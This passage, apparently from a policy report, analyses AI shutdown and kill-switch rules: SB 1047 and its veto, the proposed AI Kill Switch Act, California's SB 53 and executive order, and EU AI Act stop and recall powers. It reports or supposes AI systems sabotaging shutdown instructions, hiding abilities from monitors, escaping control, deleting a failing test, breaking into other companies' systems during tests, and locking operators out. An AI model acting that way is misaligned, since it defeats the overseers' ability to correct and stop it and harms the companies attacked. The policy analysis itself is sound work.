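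The final text lightened the duties but kept them. A developer had to take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards, and could not release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Unlike the shutdown clause, these provisions were not limited to derivatives "controlled by a developer", so a developer deciding whether to publish weights had to consider what other people might do with them. Lawmakers used that limit in several places, including the duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting, so they probably left it out of the rules on release deliberately.

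The final version also made it harder to shift responsibility to someone else, because the fine-tuning now had to cost more than $10 million as well as exceed 3 × 10^25 operations. The longest retraining run in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. A comparable attack on a covered model would cost more because the model would be much larger, but the cost could be almost 100,000 times as high and still fall below the $10 million threshold.

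Not every opponent thought the bill treated derivatives too strictly. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained to the Assembly committee that the 5 June version gave derivatives special treatment. It feared this would favour the largest existing models and products built on them over new models trained from scratch. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was willing to support the bill if lawmakers amended it.

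### How supporters answered

Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The sponsors' summary points out that reasonable care is a common legal standard, which people already have to meet under ordinary negligence law. A developer would not have broken the law just because somebody misused its model.

The final text also narrowed which harms counted. It excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. According to the sponsors, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the developer's actions. Kapoor and colleagues thought the open-weights debate had neglected a similar question about added risk. Financial penalties for violating the main safety duties applied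 only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The sponsors added that someone who fine-tuned a model for less than $10 million had no obligations under the bill. The software company that adapted Ergo would have been free to do so. The committee also tried to give open-source developers a voice by reserving one of five seats for them on a new board that would oversee the rules. The final bill expanded the board to nine members but still reserved only one seat for open source.

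OpenAI's data filtering and attack-style testing for gpt-oss a year later suggest that a developer could meet a standard like this. The bill would have required broadly similar work from developers of covered models, including tests that considered later modifications. But OpenAI judged the results itself, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general or a court might later have disagreed with its judgement.

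The remaining dispute was partly about values. Supporters thought a developer should not publish a model that cheap retraining could turn into real help for someone planning a mass-casualty attack, and they intended the bill to prevent such releases. Opponents feared that developers would also hold back useful models because nobody could say in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. The bill's text supports the prediction that some developers would have released less, but it does not show how many releases California would have lost or how many of those would have been dangerous.

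The limited shutdown duty and the strict release rule make sense together. The bill required developers to keep the ability to shut down a hosted model in case they discovered a danger later. Because developers cannot withdraw a model once they have released its weights, the bill also required them to consider the danger before release. Critics who focused on the kill switch were often attacking the part of the bill that required the least of open-weight developers.

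### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In the veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what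 AI systems can do. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

Newsom's veto message did not give the shutdown clause or the effect on open models as a reason, although both had dominated much of the public argument. But his point about size also applies to shutdown. Models that run on a laptop are the hardest to stop once people have downloaded them, and they usually cost far less than $100 million to train, so the final bill's shutdown duty and pre-release safety checks would not have covered most of them.

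## What later laws and bills mean by shutdown

In its final form, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. In July 2026, almost two years after Newsom vetoed it, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a national bill on the same subject. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to require certain companies to keep the technical ability to do four things:

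1. Stop inference.
2. End users' access.
3. Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down". It lists stopping inference separately, so shutting down presumably means something more, such as also halting training. It can't mean deletion, because a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system has been running). Early versions of SB 1047, by contrast, would have let courts order deletion. Preservation makes more sense while investigators work out what happened, and it lets the company restart the model afterwards, though the bill sets no end date for an order.

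Companies that host their own models can already do most of this. Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 user within hours in June. The third ability is harder, as Anthropic found when it could not separate foreign users from American ones. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, calls building such functions "costly and burdensome". That probably applies more to the selective measures than to a complete halt.

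DHS would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which could include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The term and the measures closely resemble those in O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper. A connection is therefore likely, but it is unconfirmed because neither the bill nor the sponsors' press release credits the paper. O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to models that users reach through an interface, and the bill has much the same limit.

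### Which companies the bill covers

A company would have to meet three conditions. It must operate a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the system to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

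The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $3 per chip per hour, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours. H200 chips running at 40% of their rough peak of 10^15 operations per second would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in those chip-hours, half of SB 1047's threshold. If rents fell by half, a model could use twice as much computing power before the bill covered it. The price test is the same for every country, so a Chinese model could be covered too.

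The revenue condition could exclude new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If each model counts as a separate system, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 at any time in 2026, even though serious faults are perhaps most likely to be discovered in a model's first months. DHS could avoid this by treating all Claude models as one system, and the bill requires it to update the definitions every year. California's 2025 law, SB 53, also has a $500 million threshold, but it counts all of a developer's revenue.

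Bhargava expects few companies to reach the threshold. She reads the bill as aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them, not businesses that simply use ChatGPT. But the definition doesn't require a covered company to have developed the model, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from serving somebody else's open-weight model would appear to qualify.

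### Whether it applies to published weights

If Ergo had cost enough to develop and earned Amazon enough on Bedrock for the bill to apply, Amazon would have to be able to stop Ergo on Bedrock. Amazon also distributes Ergo through a download page, which gives users their own copy of the model. That is not much like an interface or a hosted service, so a company that only published weights would probably fall outside the bill.

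Amazon does both, and the bill's wording is less clear in its case. The duty to stop inference applies to a covered technology "of such covered entity", which suggests the copies that Amazon runs. But the bill does not mention copies or derivatives, and it has no phrase as explicit as SB 1047's "controlled by a developer". A critic could argue that the software company's version of Ergo is still Amazon's technology and that Amazon must be able to shut it down.

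Lieu has rejected that reading, saying in a CNBC interview on 6 August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. The interview is reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Lieu explained that these models are "a difficult problem" because the government can't work with a company to fix a model after release. "Once they release them onto the internet, people just take them" and can change whatever they like. Lieu did not rule out making these models "part of the alert system" later, a phrase that may refer to the bill's incident reports.

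A sponsor's interview does not bind DHS or a court. When DHS updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, it must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". This could lead it to exempt open-weight models explicitly, or to add companies that publish weights, on the ground that their models are harder to stop. If DHS added those companies and kept the four required abilities unchanged, the rule would in effect ban open release by the largest developers, as the broad reading of SB 1047's first version would have. The developers could argue in court that DHS had gone beyond what Congress allowed. A sentence limiting the duties to copies that a company operates or controls would settle the matter and match what Lieu says the bill already means.

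### When DHS could order a shutdown

DHS could issue an emergency order only after deciding, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
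- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last definition is very broad. A coding assistant that deleted a test because it couldn't make the code pass might count as pursuing an unintended goal. DHS would have to keep its order proportionate to the incident, so it could hardly shut down a whole model over one deleted test, but it would have a lot of discretion to decide what was proportionate.

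*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the suspension of Anthropic's models in June and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The bill as introduced is not well suited to either event.

In June, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. DHS would have struggled to call this a covered incident, because nobody reported that the model had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own, and the demonstration caused no damage on the scale the bill requires. The government would probably have had to use export controls instead, which the press release describes as an awkward tool for this purpose.

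The Hugging Face attack fits the definition of lost control much better, but it began during a test of hacking ability, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out this gap and noted that one of the models involved was unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The same exclusion could apply to later cases disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, in which their models broke into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

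The exemption arguably doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the environment had plainly stopped being controlled by the time the agents reached Hugging Face. But "other structured testing" has no such condition, so a company could rely on those words instead. Some exemption is reasonable, because researchers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would do less of it if every success counted as an incident. The exemption could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

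The timing may explain the mismatch. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. The sponsors seem to have had most of the text ready and introduced it when events made it topical.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so under this rule it could have reported as late as 4 August, six days after it shut down the last overlooked copy of its research model. The reports would help DHS learn from incidents, but DHS would need to hear about a problem some other way to issue an urgent order.

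An order takes effect even if the company objects. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the request is denied if DHS doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's ordinary rules and $20 million a day for breaching its emergency provisions, so a company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $600 million. DHS would have to check compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review. Inspectors can do this on a company's own servers because they know which machines to check.

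### The complaint that a kill switch is a back door

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while preserving government access to them. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The article argues that a kill switch would be another deliberate weakness for attackers to exploit, and that Congress would be announcing that American AI agents "must be shipped weak-by-design".

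The word "shipped" suggests a switch built into the product, which is closest to remote revocation. The comparison is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, because any company running an online service can already turn it off, so the bill would add little that an attacker could use. It might add something if companies connected their controls directly to a government system, but under the bill DHS sends orders to the company, whose staff carry them out.

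The article's argument about reliability is stronger. It accepts that the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of calls, while the bill threatens the availability of AI systems. If banks and power grids depend on a few models, a mistaken order could do a lot of damage even without a hack. Foreign governments may also hesitate to rely on models that the US government can switch off, and the June suspension gave them a reason to. The bill directs DHS to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But the section on emergency orders does not repeat that instruction and requires only that an order be proportionate.

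The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act is about detecting diverted chips, not disabling them, although CyberScoop also describes the act as a kill switch for chips.

Another opinion article, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), imagines a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, then attacks air traffic control and the power grid. The article opposes forcing companies to "embed" a switch in their AI systems, arguing that this would create new dangers for infrastructure without solving the problem. It calls for rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

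The language again suggests a switch inside the product, but in the scenario a developer can't stop a model running on its own servers. That is a fair worry, since an off switch is of little use if it depends on a password the model can change. It is a reason to keep the controls somewhere the model can't reach, such as the power supply or a separate system, and the bill would permit either. DHS would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards, which could recommend this kind of separation. Lieu cites a similar fear, that AI systems may "resist human intervention", as a reason for requiring the switch.

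Supporters reply to the economic objections with comparisons to cars. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in the sponsors' press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust companies that can stop their systems. Lieu compared the bill to crash testing and said it would not slow model development. These replies address the objection that the bill would hold back development, but not a foreign customer's worry about who controls the shutdown.

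In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the online journal *Lawfare*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object instead that it is dangerously unclear who would use the kill switches lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified. They assume none of the five meanings of shutdown.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order and the company would carry it out, which answers one of these points fairly well. The Act is much vaguer about what would stop, because it does not define "shut down" or mention copies. It lists the incidents that could justify an order, but the list is broad enough to include minor misbehaviour and still seems to miss the two events that the sponsors cite.

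### The complaint that open models are left out

Some critics think a kill switch targets the wrong models. In the newsletter *The Wrong Lever*, adakonig distinguishes models a company owns, weights that circulate freely, and technical standards that everyone adopts. adakonig argues that a kill switch works only on models a company owns, and that the more a government uses it, the more people move to weights that nobody can switch off.

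This assumes developer-hosted halting, which is what Lieu says the bill means. Customers looked at open-weight models after the June suspension, so some movement of this kind is plausible. The amount would depend on how often DHS used its power. A company that expects one short interruption every few years may well accept it to get a better model, but would plan differently if orders came every few months.

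Lieu replies that closed models are the immediate danger because they are the ones already breaking into other companies. That was a reasonable priority in August 2026, and the bill's narrow scope accurately reflects what a developer can do. The gap in the bill will matter more as downloadable models catch up. If the best of them trail closed models by three months to a year, an ability that justifies an emergency order this summer could be available in a downloadable model by next summer, and DHS would have no developer it could usefully send the order to.

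An authority would then have to act before a model's release, or go to the people who hold copies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. The draft would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies. If the government used the blocking power before release, it could keep dangerous weights from being published, which the AI Kill Switch Act can't do. The power would also revive the argument over SB 1047 about who decides that a model is too dangerous to publish.

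### The bill's prospects

In late November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If that fails, the bill lapses and has to be reintroduced. Lieu would then be better placed to push it, because Democrats take control of the House in January and on 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

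Moran, a Republican, supports the bill, and several AI safety groups have endorsed it. The sponsors cite polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. That question is too general to show what voters think about downloaded copies, and few people would oppose an off switch in the abstract.

The bill also has to compete for attention with broader ones. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in those areas. A state law requiring an off switch might survive, because a shutdown duty does not clearly fall under any of the three, but the law's reporting rules might not. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave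 in place state laws that are more protective. Lieu wants any national rule to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### California after SB 1047

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is Wiener's follow-up to SB 1047. It is mostly about disclosure and doesn't require anyone to be able to shut a model down. A version of the bill from the summer of 2025 would have required large developers to publish, in their plans for serious incidents, whether they could promptly shut down copies of models they owned and controlled.

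Even that demand was modest, since a developer could have met it by admitting that it had no such ability, and the words "owned and controlled" left out copies that other people had downloaded. The proposal did not become law. The law that Newsom signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They may describe a shutdown procedure there if they have one. They must also report such incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

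OpenAI needed ten days in July to find and halt every copy of its research model. A requirement to describe shutdown ability in public would have been useful because it would have given developers a reason to check that ability first.

Newsom returned to the subject after the incidents of 2026, signing an executive order on 18 September. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order does not yet require a shutoff but calls for experts to consider one, along with independent audits. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) followed five days later.

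Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, cautions that a kill switch might not be technically feasible. Its feasibility depends on how the experts define the term. Alex Alben, a lecturer at UCLA's law school, gives four examples of a kill switch in Daily Bruin's *The need for an AI kill switch is dire* (2026): restricting public access to closed models, recalling agents, halting the development of models, and cutting off power to the hardware.

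A developer can already restrict access to a closed model, and cutting power to a building stops whatever is running there, but halting development doesn't affect existing models. Recalling an agent is straightforward if it depends on a hosted model. If it runs on downloaded weights, recalling it raises the same problems as recalling any other published model. A European law deals with these problems most directly.

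### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a stop function very different from those in the American proposals. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

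The person with the button normally works for the organisation using the system. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on Ergo and runs it on its own machines, somebody at the bank has to be able to stop it. Amazon doesn't need to know that the bank's copy exists, and the button has no effect on anyone else's copy.

This makes Article 14 the easiest of these requirements to reconcile with published weights. It relies on the holder's control over the machine, the same control that makes it hard for a developer to revoke a copy remotely. It works when the bank wants to stop a malfunction, but not when a holder is misusing a model on purpose. It also doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot or coding assistant outside the high-risk categories.

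Of the five meanings, it is closest to halting copies held by others, though in the mildest form, because the holders halt the copies themselves.

### Withdrawal and recall

The AI Act also uses two terms from product safety law, withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal means any measure to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies to a system that the provider has already made available to deployers, and means a measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service, or the disabling of its use.

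Article 93 lets the European Commission request, where necessary and appropriate, that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can enforce the request under Article 101 by fining a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a risk that affects the whole EU, the Commission can make that offer binding.

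The act exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but Article 93 makes no exception for them. The Commission could therefore ask a developer to recall a model whose weights are public, though it is much less clear what the developer would have to do.

Withdrawal is fairly simple. If the Commission asked Amazon to withdraw Ergo, Amazon could close its download page, stop offering the model to new customers in Europe, and ask Hugging Face to take down other copies. People who already had Ergo could keep using it.

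Recall is aimed at those people. The three results in its definition suit published weights to different degrees. Returning a file is pointless because the sender can keep a copy. Amazon could disable Ergo on Bedrock, but it could not disable a downloaded copy of the plain weights. That leaves taking copies out of service, which the holders would have to do themselves.

Amazon could still do quite a lot to bring this about:

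- Tell cloud partners and known business users to stop running the model, and explain the danger.
- Publish a notice for everyone else, with a repaired version if there is one.
- Give websites and regulators the hashes of the original files.
- End the licences of European users, if the licence allows it. Apache 2.0 does not.

The words "aiming to achieve" describe the purpose of a measure and don't require that every copy stop. On that reading, a developer that took all reasonable steps would have carried out a recall even if thousands of copies were still running. The Commission could instead argue that a developer can't use its own choice to publish the weights as an excuse. But it would then be fining the developer for failing to do something impossible, and the developer would have a good case in court.

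Two details of the definitions narrow recall further. The act defines a deployer as someone using an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist running Ergo at home is not a deployer. The definition of recall also refers to an AI "system", while Article 93 refers to a "model", and the act doesn't explain what recalling one means. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds software that lets people use it. The Commission might have to argue that recalling a model means recalling the systems that contain it, many of which belong to other companies.

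National authorities can act more directly against those companies. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the act's rules, it can order the relevant operator to fix the system, withdraw it or recall it. Operators include providers, distributors and deployers. The authority can set a deadline of no more than 15 working days, and sometimes less. An order to the software company about its version of Ergo would be far more effective than a request to Amazon, if the authority knew the company had it.

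British lawmakers faced the same difficulty. During its 2023 inquiry into large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Microsoft and Meta about recalling a model after release. Its February 2024 report concluded that banning openly available models entirely would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It recommended that the government's AI Safety Institute develop new ways to identify and track models after release, without which a recall is unlikely to succeed.

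### Matching the texts to the five meanings

The table compares the main American and European texts with the five meanings of shutdown. None of the texts requires a developer to lock its weights with a key, and none requires chips that somebody can switch off.

| Text | Closest meaning | Effect on copies that people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version (February 2024) | Developer-hosted halting on a narrow reading, remote revocation on a broad one | On the broad reading, the developer had to be able to stop almost all of them |
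| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Developer-hosted halting, with a limited duty on cloud companies to halt copies held by others | Only those run by very large cloud customers |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | Remote revocation, in the legal sense | A licensee who removes the marking function must stop using the system once the developer revokes the licence |
| SB 53, summer 2025 version | Developer-hosted halting, as a disclosure only | None |
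| SB 53, as signed | None of the five | None |
| Newsom's executive order (2026) | Still to be decided | Still to be decided |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Developer-hosted halting, extended to other large companies that serve a model | None, according to Lieu, though the text could cover a host that earns $500 million from a model |
| Chip Security Act, House committee version | None of the five, since it requires verification and no off switch | None directly, though location records could help find large machines abroad |
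| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Halting copies held by others, with the holder in charge of the button | Each organisation using a high-risk system can stop its own |
| EU AI Act, withdrawal under Article 93 | None of the five, since it ends further supply | None |
| EU AI Act, recall under Article 93 | Developer-hosted halting, plus an effort to get other holders to stop | Professional users whom the developer can reach and persuade |
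| EU AI Act, orders under Article 79 | Halting copies held by others | Systems whose operators the authorities can identify |
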